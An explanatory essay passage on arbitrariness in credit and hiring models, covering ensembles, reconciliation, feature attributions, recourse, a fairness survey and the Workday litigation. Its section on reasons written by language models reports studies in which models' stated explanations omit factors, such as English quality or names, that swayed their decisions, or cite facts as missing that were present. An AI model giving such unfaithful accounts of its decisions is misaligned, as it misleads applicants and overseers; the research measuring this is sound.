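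*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) requires less agreement among the models. Its selective ensemble applies a statistical test to the vote. It returns the majority answer if a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven no more than 5% of the time, and otherwise abstains. With 100 models, a 61–39 split passes and a 60–40 split does not. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 52–48 about 76% of the time, so this system abstains on the borrower too.

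The two methods start to give different results as the lender adds models. If 10,000 models split 5,200 to 4,800 against the borrower, a selective ensemble would refuse her, because the majority is hardly in doubt. Cooper and colleagues' program would still abstain, because her self-consistency is still 0.50. A selective ensemble protects her from a result that depends on which seeds were used, but it can still refuse her when nearly half of the models would approve her. Cooper and colleagues criticise it for not addressing the kind of arbitrariness they measure.

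### How many people get no answer

Black and colleagues tested selective ensembles of neural networks on seven datasets, two of them about credit. They varied the random seed and compared 24 single models with 24 ensembles.

| | German credit data | Taiwanese credit data |
|---|---|---|
| People on whom at least two single models disagreed | 57.0% | 8.2% |
| People to whom two selective ensembles gave opposite answers | 0% | 0% |
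| Undecided, with 10 models per ensemble | 29.1% | 3.9% |
| Undecided, with 20 models per ensemble | 16.5% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy of a plain majority vote of 20 models | 74.7% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy of a selective ensemble of 20, counting undecided people as errors | 66.4% | 81.0% |

The zeros refer only to opposite answers. One ensemble can still abstain on a borrower whom another approves, so the seeds can affect whether she gets an automatic answer. An ensemble of only five models always abstains at this setting, because even a 5–0 vote would happen by chance more than 6% of the time.

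The last two rows show that a lender loses little by abstaining. When a selective ensemble answers, it gives the same answer as a plain vote, so the difference in accuracy comes from the people on whom it abstains. In the German data, these were 16.5% of people, and the plain vote classified about half of them correctly (8.3% of the total). The proportion was also roughly half in the Taiwanese data, so a majority vote was about as good as a coin toss for these borrowers.

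Training 20 small credit models instead of one takes very little extra computing. Cooper and colleagues trained several million models in about ten hours of computing. Retraining a large language model takes far more, and an employer that rents one cannot retrain it. The employer could instead run the model on several rewrites of each application and take a majority vote, but in Priest's trial, voting over three rewrites barely made decisions more stable.

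Cooper and colleagues' stricter cut-off leaves more people undecided. On the income-prediction data, the ensemble abstained on roughly 23% of people and was wrong about only 8% of the people it decided, compared with 17% for a single random forest. The models were wrong about nearly 40% of the people the ensemble abstained on. If whoever decides those cases does no better, the overall error rate is about 15%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from passing the hard cases to someone else.

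To reduce abstentions, they also tried a double vote, in which each voter is itself the majority vote of several models. The share of men left undecided fell from 28.4% to 5.4%, and the share of women from 11.2% to 2.0%, but the error rate among people who got an answer rose to 14%. A double vote can also hide real disagreement. If 60% of single models would refuse a borrower, and each voter combined 101 independent models, about 98% of the voters would refuse her. In practice the effect is weaker, because the models in each voter share a training sample.

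### Who decides the undecided cases

In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that abstaining on a loan application often amounts to refusing it, because the borrower gets no money either way. Abstaining helps the borrower only if someone then decides the application, so a lender that adopts this remedy has to say who will decide, and by when.

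A loan officer is the obvious choice to decide the applications referred to staff. At the rates in the table, a lender with 10,000 applications a month would refer 230 if its data resembled the Taiwanese set and 1,650 if its data resembled the German one. The officer can improve on the models by getting information they lacked, such as a recent payslip. An officer who only rereads the same file may do no better, and a colleague might reach the opposite decision. Neither trial included human reviewers, so neither measured how good the final decisions would be.

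Undecided cases can also be more common in one group, as they were among men in the income data. Cooper and colleagues rarely found large gaps, and they argue that abstaining unevenly may still be better than giving one group more arbitrary and less accurate decisions. Whether abstaining harms the group depends on how the undecided cases are reviewed. A job seeker could lose the vacancy if the review is slow, but a careful review could save a borrower from a wrong refusal.

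Even the people who get an answer may not benefit equally. On the New York mortgage data, the double vote reduced false negatives from 10.1% to 8.0% among Hispanic or Latino people and from 9.4% to 5.8% among everyone else, so the gap between the groups grew from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. A lender should therefore compare groups on how many people it leaves undecided, the errors among the rest, and the decisions the undecided people eventually receive.

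### Mistakes that every model makes

A vote among models cannot expose an error that they all share. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models to classify medical images, in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. The 50 models disagreed on 1.2% of cases for one combination of images and model type, and on 50% for another. In some other cases, all 50 gave the same wrong diagnosis, so an abstaining ensemble would never send those cases to a person. A lender can look for such errors by also having staff review a random sample of the unanimous refusals.

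A more accurate model can reduce disagreement while still giving everyone a decision. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network on breast ultrasound images, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of cases on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and overall agreement hardly changed. But about 5% of the X-rays became disputed or stopped being disputed, so an upgrade can change which people receive arbitrary decisions.

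### Reconciling two models

Voting leaves the models as they are. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the disagreement to improve them. The procedure takes two models that predict probabilities, and works as follows:

1. Find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than a chosen margin ε.
2. Split these people into those for whom the first model's prediction is higher and those for whom the second's is.
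3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with what actually happened, using data that neither model was trained on.
4. Take the model and group with the largest error, weighted by the size of the group, and shift that model's predictions for the group so that their average is correct.
5. Repeat until the models disagree about less than a chosen share α of people.

Suppose a lender has fresh records on 10,000 borrowers. For 1,000 of them, model A predicts a 70% chance of repayment on average and model B predicts 50%. If 68% of these borrowers repaid, B was 18 points too low, so the procedure adds 18 points to B's prediction for each of them. The two averages differ by at least ε, so the true rate cannot be within ε/2 of both, and at least one model is always noticeably wrong. The correction reduces B's mean squared error, also called its Brier score, by

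μ · Δ²

where μ is the group's share of all borrowers and Δ is the correction. Here that is 0.1 × 0.18², or about 0.003. Because every correction reduces the error by a minimum amount, the process has to stop.

Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. This is compatible with the many competing models that Marx and colleagues found, because those were all of one restricted type, and an improved model may no longer be of that type. For example, a simple points system might become a points system with a list of exceptions.

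The procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but their shared prediction may be wrong. Roth and colleagues imagine a forecaster who knows only the date. Perhaps every day has a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's true chance is either 0% or 100%. The forecaster could not distinguish these cases using any record of past weather. For the same reason, reconciliation cannot reveal a particular borrower's true chance of repaying.

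Roth and colleagues describe a model that anyone can challenge by naming a group for which its average prediction is wrong. The model changes if both the group and the error are large enough. A consumer organisation with good data could bring such a challenge, but a single borrower could not challenge her own score, because a group of one is too small to test.

### What reconciliation needs, and how it performed

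The amount of fresh data required grows roughly in proportion to

1 / (α³ · ε²)

so halving the share of people still in dispute takes about eight times as much data. Small groups are the main difficulty. If only 20 people in the fresh data are in dispute, the standard error of their repayment rate is about 11 percentage points, far too large to choose between predictions of 58% and 62%. Lenders have a further problem, because they see repayments only from people they approved, and the disputed borrowers may include many whom they refused.

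Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the procedure on 4,517 pairs of models, using five standard datasets, including the German credit data. The models in each pair were similarly accurate, but their predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points for at least 5% of people. The procedure always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit was in the thousands. It generally made the models more accurate and nearly always eliminated all disagreements of more than 20 points.

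That margin is wide for a lender that uses a threshold. The borrower who scores 58% under one seed and 62% under another gets opposite decisions, even though her two scores count as agreeing under a 20-point margin. Behzad and colleagues mention that other researchers have extended the method to seek agreement on the decision as well as the probability.

They also combined larger sets of models by reconciling them one after another. The reconciled model's Brier score was 0.032 lower than a majority vote's and 0.012 lower than a randomly chosen model's. The random choice did better than the vote, probably because a vote gives only yes or no and the Brier score rewards graded probabilities. Averaging the models' numerical predictions beat reconciliation by 0.130. A few bad models that predicted at random soon ruined the vote but not the reconciled model.

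The final error also depends on the order in which the program takes the models. On the income data, one order gave an error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. If a program picks the order at random, the result still depends on a random seed, which is the problem the remedy was meant to fix.

The evidence that reconciliation protects minorities is limited. Behzad and colleagues prove that if one model is accurate for a group, reconciliation will make the other nearly as accurate for it, provided the group's share of the population is at least √(4ε + 3α). At the settings in their tests, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this minimum is 97%, so the guarantee does not cover any minority. When they replaced one model's predictions for a racial minority with random numbers, reconciliation repaired most of the damage. But random predictions are unusually easy to detect, and a real model's errors would probably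 be subtler.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents a newer version of the method. A Rashomon set is a set of models that perform about equally well. The method starts with the pairs of models that disagree most, and often brings disagreement close to zero. Models with a shared bias do not disagree, so a separate step checks each model against the outcomes of the people in a held-out dataset who are most similar to the person being assessed. If most of the model's errors on those people go in the same direction, this step shifts its prediction.

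Another step, which Haghighat and colleagues call outlier correction, seems risky in lending. It finds training records that contradict the good models' predictions and reverses the recorded outcomes. If a borrower repaid although the models gave her a very high probability of default, the lender would retrain on data that records her as having defaulted. This may remove clerical errors, but it could also destroy the evidence that the models are wrong about people like her.

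Even when reconciliation works well, some people's predictions remain in dispute. Roth and colleagues suggest sending these people to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction favours them, which is similar to Singh and Castillo's lowest-score policy. They argue that this is practical for an institution because there will be few such people.

### Disclosure, review near the threshold, and lots

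A lender could also keep its model and report, with each score, how much equally good models disagree about that applicant. The borrower's letter might say that 48 of 100 such models would have approved her, which would give her a strong reason to ask for a review. Meyer and colleagues suggest that a model's documentation should at least report how many test cases get conflicting predictions. The lender still has to train the extra models, and reporting the disagreement changes no decisions unless someone acts on it.

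Sending everyone near the threshold to a human reviewer requires only one model. It works well if those are the applicants on whom retrained models disagree, as Singh and Castillo found with simple scoring models. For neural networks, Black and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's confidence may not indicate whether retrained models would agree with it. For example, a borrower might score 45% under the lender's seed and 65% under another, and staff who review only scores between 55% and 65% would not see her file.

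A lottery suits an employer with more near-equal candidates than openings. The employer can run several models and enter only the applicants on whom they disagree into the draw. Jain and colleagues tested a lottery of this kind on Swiss unemployment data.

### The survey

Meyer and colleagues asked people subject to such decisions which of these remedies they would prefer. They analysed 358 responses from US adults, whose average age was 36, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each respondent read about one of eight uses of AI: offering a preventive care plan, putting employees on probation, detecting tumours, choosing whom to audit for tax, upgrading airline passengers, rebooking passengers from a full flight, giving early access to a shopping app, and deleting fake reviews. The main survey omitted résumé screening and loan approval, which a preliminary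 study had included, so job probation is the closest scenario to hiring.

Respondents first learned about multiplicity from an example of two models that make different mistakes about cats and dogs. They then read their scenario and rated how fair it was to use AI in it. Next, they learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often as the first but disagreed with the first in some cases, and they rated the system again.

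Average ratings did not change significantly after participants learned that multiplicity applied to their scenario. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement that the AI would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12, and agreement that using it was appropriate rose by 0.13. This is only weak evidence that people do not mind multiplicity, because participants had already read that it was common before giving their first ratings, so the survey did not measure the effect of first learning about it.

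Respondents' views on remedies were much clearer. Each respondent made eight choices between two randomly selected options, some of which carried a small cost, such as $5 on a plane ticket. The table shows how often people chose each option when it was offered (the middle four figures are calculated from reported differences).

| What to do when the two models disagree | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
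| Train a more complex model | 60% |
| Give the person the better outcome | 58% |
| Use the original model's answer | 42% |
| Give the person the worse outcome | 33% |
| Choose at random | 28% |

People preferred a human expert more strongly when the stakes were high. They usually avoided options with an extra cost, but this tendency was not clear for tumours, care plans or job probation. Before seeing any of the options, the 358 respondents also answered an open question about what to do. Of these, 244 mentioned a human decision and only 10 mentioned a random one, mostly for flights.

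Meyer and colleagues suggest combining the two most popular remedies by using an ensemble to reduce disagreement and having a person decide the rest, which is close to what an abstaining ensemble does. They also warn that ensembles can hide multiplicity and so make a decision harder to challenge.

### Does the survey count against lotteries?

The philosophical case for lotteries applies when people have equal claims to something that cannot go to all of them. Few of the survey's scenarios are like this. A hospital can usually offer further tests to everyone whose scan might show a tumour, so Broome's theory gives no reason to allocate the tests by lottery. Flight upgrades are closer to what Broome had in mind, and respondents most often thought of a random choice themselves in that scenario.

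The scenarios also gave human judgement an advantage. Respondents read that the organisation had tested its AI by checking how often it agreed with human experts, which makes the experts' decisions the standard of correctness. They did not read that two experts might disagree. Someone who knew that two loan officers would reach different decisions on the same application might object less to a coin toss.

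One result supports determinism, since respondents chose the original model's answer more often than a random one. Meyer and colleagues suggest that a fixed model may seem more predictable and accountable, though they note that someone who encounters the system only once cannot predict the result either way. But respondents chose the original model's answer less than half the time, so they did not regard using one model and ignoring the others as a good solution.

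An employer can use a survey to learn which procedures applicants are likely to trust, and an employer that announced a lottery without explaining it should expect complaints. But a survey cannot show that a lottery is unfair, because people may overlook how much chance the alternatives already involve. A more direct test would be to describe two equally qualified applicants for one job and ask respondents to choose between a coin toss, a manager's preference and a model whose training seed happens to favour one of them. Researchers could also tell some respondents that they are the applicant in dispute. Meyer and colleagues expect that people in that position would judge the system less fair.

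## Tests of the explanations given for a score

Unlike the people in that survey, a real applicant rarely learns that two equally good models can produce different decisions. She has to judge the system by the decision she receives and perhaps a few reasons for it. To assess those reasons, she would need to know whether she would get the same ones if the lender ran the system again, whether they are true of the model used to refuse her, and whether an equally good model would have produced them. A deterministic system ensures only that the reasons stay the same. They may still be false, or depend on which of several good models the lender happened to train.

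### From a score to a reason

US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) explains that lenders usually calculate how much each fact in the applicant's file contributed to the prediction, then list the facts that contributed most in a letter. Researchers call these calculated contributions feature attributions.

A common kind is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Suppose a model uses M facts about a person. To find the contribution of fact k, the software picks a set S of the other facts and fills in everything outside S with values from other people's files. It then restores the person's real value for k and measures how far the score moves. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these movements over all possible sets:

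φ_k = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the average score when only the facts in S are the person's own.

For a model that just adds up weighted facts, each fact's contribution is simply its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose the average borrower has a 75% chance of repaying, spends 30% of her income on debt and has a ten-year credit history. A new applicant spends 40% and has a two-year history. If the model deducts 1.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of income spent on debt and 0.5 for each missing year of history, debt lowers her score by 15 points and history lowers it by 4. She scores 56%, so a lender that requires 60% refuses her and names debt as the main reason.

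More complex models have too many sets of features to try, so the software usually works from a sample, and the reasons can change when the sample does. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the person's file fixed and reran only SHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values. For one refused borrower in the German credit data, the first run highlighted the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length, while the second highlighted savings, the checking account and credit history.

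That borrower was unusual, because the leading reason on the German data generally stayed the same in about 96% of runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, a much larger dataset, two runs for the same person and the same neural network gave different leading reasons 43% of the time. The reasons could change between runs even when the prediction was confident.

A lender could fix the seed of the explanation program, but this would only repeat one of the possible lists of reasons. Hwang and colleagues tested a more stable method, which compares the applicant with a small set of typical borrowers instead of a random sample. In 89% of comparisons for a decision tree, its top three reasons differed markedly from those calculated with all the training data. The figure for random sampling was 6%. The stable method isn't exactly wrong, since it compares the applicant with a different group. But a lender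 that judged methods only by repeatability would choose it without noticing the difference.

### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose the lender could have used a second, equally accurate model that deducts only 0.3 points for each extra point of debt and 2 points for each missing year of credit history. The applicant would again score 56%, but the lender would now tell her that her credit history is too short.

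| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost for debt | 15 | 3 |
| Points lost for short history | 4 | 16 |
| Score | 56% | 56% |
| Score if she cuts debt payments to 37% of income | 60.5% | 56.9% |
| Score if she waits two years | 57% | 60% |

Each explanation is true of the model it describes. But if she follows one model's advice and the lender then uses the other model, it will refuse her again. Two such models can be equally accurate if most past borrowers with heavy debts also had short credit histories, because the data cannot show which of the two mattered.

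Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often reasons change in this way. They used data on credit card customers, borrowers and drivers seeking insurance. For each dataset, they trained 100 models that differed only in their seeds. They also trained 1,224 models of several types and kept the best 36. They calculated Shapley values for 1,000 people, using the same samples for every model so that sampling could not cause differences between the models' values.

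The table gives the chance that the explanations for the same person's score differ between two models. A contradiction means at least one of the top five facts counts against the person in one model and in her favour in the other.

| | Credit cards | Loans | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different top three, models differing only in seed | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| Different top three, 36 best models | 79% | 60% | 77% |
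| Contradiction, models differing only in seed | 9% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Contradiction, 36 best models | 55% | 29% | 24% |

The first two rows count any change in the top three, even if two of the reasons stay the same. A lender would also accept many of the 1,000 people and never show them a list of reasons. Even so, the explanations varied much more than the decisions. When the researchers set the threshold to accept half of the people, two models gave different decisions for only 4% to 13% of them.

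How closely models agreed on a person's score was also a poor guide to how closely they agreed on the reasons for it. On the credit card and insurance data, the two were almost unrelated. A lender that trains many models and reviews only the cases where their decisions conflict would therefore miss the applicant above, because both models reject her.

### Advice that stops working

Recourse is a change that a refused applicant could make to be accepted. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, call recourse valid if an applicant who makes the change then gets the favourable decision. In their example, a lender tells a borrower to raise her credit score by 50 points. This may take months, and the lender may have replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

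Feature attributions were not designed to tell people how to reverse a decision. Cheon and colleagues describe a person whom a model trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset would refuse. The four facts with the largest Shapley values included her age, which she cannot change, and her use of available credit, which would not have reversed the decision however she changed it. Only changes to her income and her number of credit lines could have reversed it. The stated reasons could therefore describe the model accurately without helping her.

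One proposal is to rank facts by a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to a fact that would lead to approval. In one example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. She would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that fact scores 1, while her age scores 0.

Advice that works for one model may fail for an equally good one. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, studied people in the German credit data who were refused by at least half of 24 similar linear models. With a limit on the total size of the changes, an average of 92.5% could satisfy any one model, but only 57.2% could satisfy all 24 with the same set of changes. When Jabbari raised the limit to two and a half times its original size, 99.7% could satisfy all 24, so people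 who can make larger changes are much less exposed to the lender's choice of model.

Lenders could therefore recommend larger changes that should be enough for approval under most future models. Ganesh and colleagues tested this approach on 39 datasets and found that it pushes people towards the profile of the majority and widens disparities between groups. They suggest that the lender should share the burden by choosing, from equally good replacement models, one that would approve applicants who followed its earlier advice. That would also give the lender a reason for its choice that it could explain to applicants.

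### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write an explanation of its own decision, but the explanation may not match what determined that decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which include a factor that did not.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automated search for factors that influence a model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasoning. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it. The model under test decides both, and the researchers check whether more decisions change in one direction than in the other. Where the decision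 changed, another model reads the reasoning. If the factor appears as a reason in no more than 30% of these cases, the researchers count it as an unstated influence.

Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured female candidates and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black Americans, without giving gender or race as a reason. In lending, three models approved applications written in good English more often. These effects were small, changing acceptance rates by 3.4 percentage points on average.

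The dental hygienist described earlier, whose loan depended on the quality of her English, comes from this study. When her application contained grammatical errors, Gemma 3 12B's explanation was that her credit score was too low. When the English was flawless, the explanation included the same credit score but gave more weight to her low debts and stable job. Neither explanation mentioned her English. The model's answers were sampled, so this pair alone could be a coincidence. But across 2,191 applications, good English raised the approval rate by 3.5 percentage points, and the explanations cited language as a reason in only 1% of the cases where the decision changed.

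Greedy decoding does not remove these unstated influences. When the researchers ran Gemma 3 12B at temperature zero on the hiring task, four factors that had affected decisions in the main tests still shifted them by 0.2 to 2.6 points, always in the same direction. They also checked the search method by instructing a model to apply 40 hidden preferences, and the search found 34 of them. The method's main weakness is that a rewrite can change more than the intended factor. Some unstated factors may also be legitimate.

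Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether such reasons affect a model's choices, using encyclopedia entries as candidates instead of job applicants. Small open models chose the entry that answered a question, then said what was missing from one they had rejected. Rastogi added the missing fact to that entry and asked again. The main group of three models chose the entry more often with this fact added than with an irrelevant sentence added, so the stated reasons had some effect. A second group of models showed no clear effect.

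About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the entry already contained the supposedly missing fact. Yet the models made the same choice in all 1,264 cases where Rastogi repeated the request unchanged. A hiring model with the same fault could reject a nurse every time for lacking a licence that is on her résumé.

The best evidence in favour of these explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Other language models acted as the observers and made predictions with and without the explanation. If A is the observers' accuracy, the benefit of the explanation is

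(A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

An observer whose prediction accuracy improves from 70% to 79% has made 30% of the possible gain. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations gave observers between 11% and 37% of the possible gain. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. But roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction.

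These results are compatible with the omissions that *Biases in the Blind Spot* reports. An explanation can predict most decisions by correctly identifying the main factors, such as income and debt, while leaving out a minor one. That minor factor may decide the case for an applicant near the threshold.

### Simple rules and the choices behind them

A lender could avoid many of these problems by using a simple scoring rule. Brunet and colleagues note that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued against relying on after-the-fact explanations of opaque models in high-stakes decisions. With a short points table, an applicant can check every deduction herself, so she can be sure the explanation matches the rule. The lender may not lose much accuracy either. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, cite work by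 Semenova and others showing that when many models perform about equally well, some can be simple.

The explanation still has to be complete. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) asked 20 language models to explain refusals under exact rules, such as those for US public housing. One family had more than $100,000 in assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone was enough to exclude it. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. The family could reduce its assets below the limit, reapply and be refused again because of the home.

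Arunkumar counted an explanation as useful if changing the facts it cited could reverse the decision. When several rules applied, the leading commercial models gave useful explanations 92% to 99% of the time, and small open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. When a decision had four or more separate reasons, the average for the commercial models fell to 84%. Asking the models for every reason helped the weaker ones considerably, but a lender with an exact rule can do better by using ordinary software to list the reasons.

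A complete and exact explanation of a rule does not show that the lender had a good reason to choose that rule. The 78 scoring models that Singh and Castillo found for Catalan prisons agreed about most people but gave the same facts quite different weights. Brunet and colleagues calculate how far a weight can vary in a type of linear model called ridge regression. If the facts are independent of one another, fact k can have any weight in the range

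θ*_k ± √( ε / (mean of x_k² + α) )

where θ*_k is the best weight, x_k is the value of the fact, ε is the extra error that the lender will tolerate, and α is a penalty that keeps weights small. Suppose the mean of x_k² is 1, α is negligible and ε is 0.01. The weight can then move by 0.1 in either direction. If the best weight is 0.05, one acceptable rule adds points for a fact and another deducts them. The range is wider when facts are related. If two facts have a correlation of 0.9, as debt and credit history might, each weight can move by about 0.23.

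Even when the weights are settled, the main reason for a low score can depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose she gets 20 of a possible 60 points for income and 5 of a possible 30 for credit history. Compared with a perfect score, she loses 40 points on income and 25 on history, so income is the main reason. If the average borrower gets 25 points for income and 20 for history, she is only 5 points behind on income but 15 behind on history, so history is the main reason. A lender can avoid picking a main reason by giving her the whole points table and the score she needs, so she can work out which changes would be enough.

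## Laws and court cases on challenging a score

A US lender does not have to give a rejected applicant its full scoring table. What an applicant can demand depends on where she lives, whether she applied for a loan or a job, and whether a public body or a private company rejected her.

| Decision | Notice and reasons | Correction of data | Human review | Proof that the score is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
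| US loan | The main specific reasons | Errors in a credit report | No general right | No individual right |
| US job with a private employer (federal law) | Usually none | Errors in a background or credit report | None | Only if applicants show that a protected group does worse |
| Dismissal from a protected US public job | Notice and a hearing | A fair chance to check the score | The hearing | Only that the policy is rational |
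| EU decision by software alone (GDPR) | How the software used the person's data | Any inaccurate personal data | In most cases | No individual right |
| EU decision using a high-risk system (AI Act) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Through the GDPR | Staff must oversee the system, but nobody has a right to a second decision | The developer reports accuracy to regulators and customers |

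Most of these rights concern false data, missing explanations or discrimination against a group. A refusal can involve none of these problems and still depend on the random seed used to train the model.

### Reasons for a refused loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send her an adverse action notice with either the specific main reasons or a statement that she can ask for them. Failing to reach a qualifying score is not a specific enough reason. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also lets her get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the bureau must generally investigate within 30 days.

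These rights help a borrower whose file still shows a debt she has paid, but they do little for the woman who scored 58% when the threshold was 60%. Her file is correct, and the lender can truthfully tell her that her debts are too high for her income. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives should be factors it actually considered or scored. A seed is not one of them, so the lender need not tell her that an equally good model would have given her 62%.

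A rejected loan applicant cannot insist that a person look at her file again, or that the lender prove its model valid. Regulation B contains a standard for statistically sound scoring systems, but it mainly determines whether a lender may consider an applicant's age. The standard also concerns how well a system separates good borrowers from bad ones overall. A model can do this well even if its decisions about applicants near the threshold depend on the random seed.

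In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB took the position that a lender cannot avoid giving specific reasons by using a model too complex to explain, or by ticking the nearest reason on a sample form. The circulars only interpret ECOA and Regulation B, which impose the duty and make no exception for complicated models, so the duty would remain if the CFPB withdrew them. A notice can meet the formal requirements and still give an unreliable reason, such as a factor that an equally good model would hardly have used.

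### The duty to search for a less discriminatory model

Multiplicity has had more influence on discrimination law. In a disparate-impact claim, the applicants have to show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, but not that the lender meant to discriminate. The lender then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If it does, the applicants can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet that need with less harm.

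Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argued in 2022 that multiplicity changes the last of these steps. If many models are equally accurate and some are less harsh on a disadvantaged group, a lender cannot defend using a harsher one by saying that accuracy required it. But applicants can hardly find the less harsh model without the lender's data and code. In 2024 Black, Barocas and other co-authors therefore argued that the law should require the lender to make a reasonable search for one.

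Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models and tests each on 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants:

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 450 | 75% |
| Model B | 580 | 500 | 86% |

A duty to search would push the lender towards model B, which is a real improvement and doesn't reduce accuracy. It would also give the lender a reason for its choice of model, unlike picking a seed out of habit. But the 50 extra approvals among Black applicants are a net figure. Model B might approve 90 Black applicants whom A would refuse, and refuse 40 whom A would approve. Those 40 cannot complain of disparate impact, because the lender chose the model that treats their group better, but no one has given them a reason why they in particular should be refused.

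*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) points to evidence that choosing a model by adding more requirements can overfit, so that the advantage disappears when the model is applied to new people.

Federal support for disparate-impact claims in lending has weakened. In April 2025 a presidential order directed agencies to give such cases less priority, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed rewriting Regulation B so that it would no longer recognise them under ECOA. If the courts accept that reading, the duty to search loses its basis in ECOA. It would still have a basis in states whose own laws allow disparate-impact claims, and in mortgage lending, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. A borrower's right to specific reasons does not depend on disparate-impact law.

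### Mobley v. Workday

Federal law does not generally require private employers to tell applicants why they were rejected or that software scored them. Applicants who suspect the software was at fault have mostly had to rely on discrimination law. The main test is a case against Workday, whose recruiting software many large US companies use.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and that all of them rejected him, some allegedly within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, which cites Reuters. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing staff, which may lead the tools to reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this, saying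 that the tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent, not as his prospective employer, and the court allowed this theory in July 2024. When many employers use the same vendor's score, applicants can therefore challenge the vendor directly instead of suing each employer.

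The plaintiffs won several further rulings in 2026. In March, the judge again let disparate-impact claims go ahead (Mealey's, *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt*, 2026). In July, she refused Workday an early appeal on whether job applicants can bring such claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The claims under California law also survived. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday can be directly liable under that law for what it does on an employer's behalf, and that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday runs its screening from its California headquarters. The judge struck out a new argument that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the same tools on its own applicants.

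A May 2026 ruling on evidence was less helpful to the plaintiffs, who had asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects these results because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, since Workday has no right to obtain it on demand. Yet some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. An applicant who wants to know whether a score was valid can therefore find that the vendor's tests are privileged and that the vendor and the employer each send her to the other for the data.

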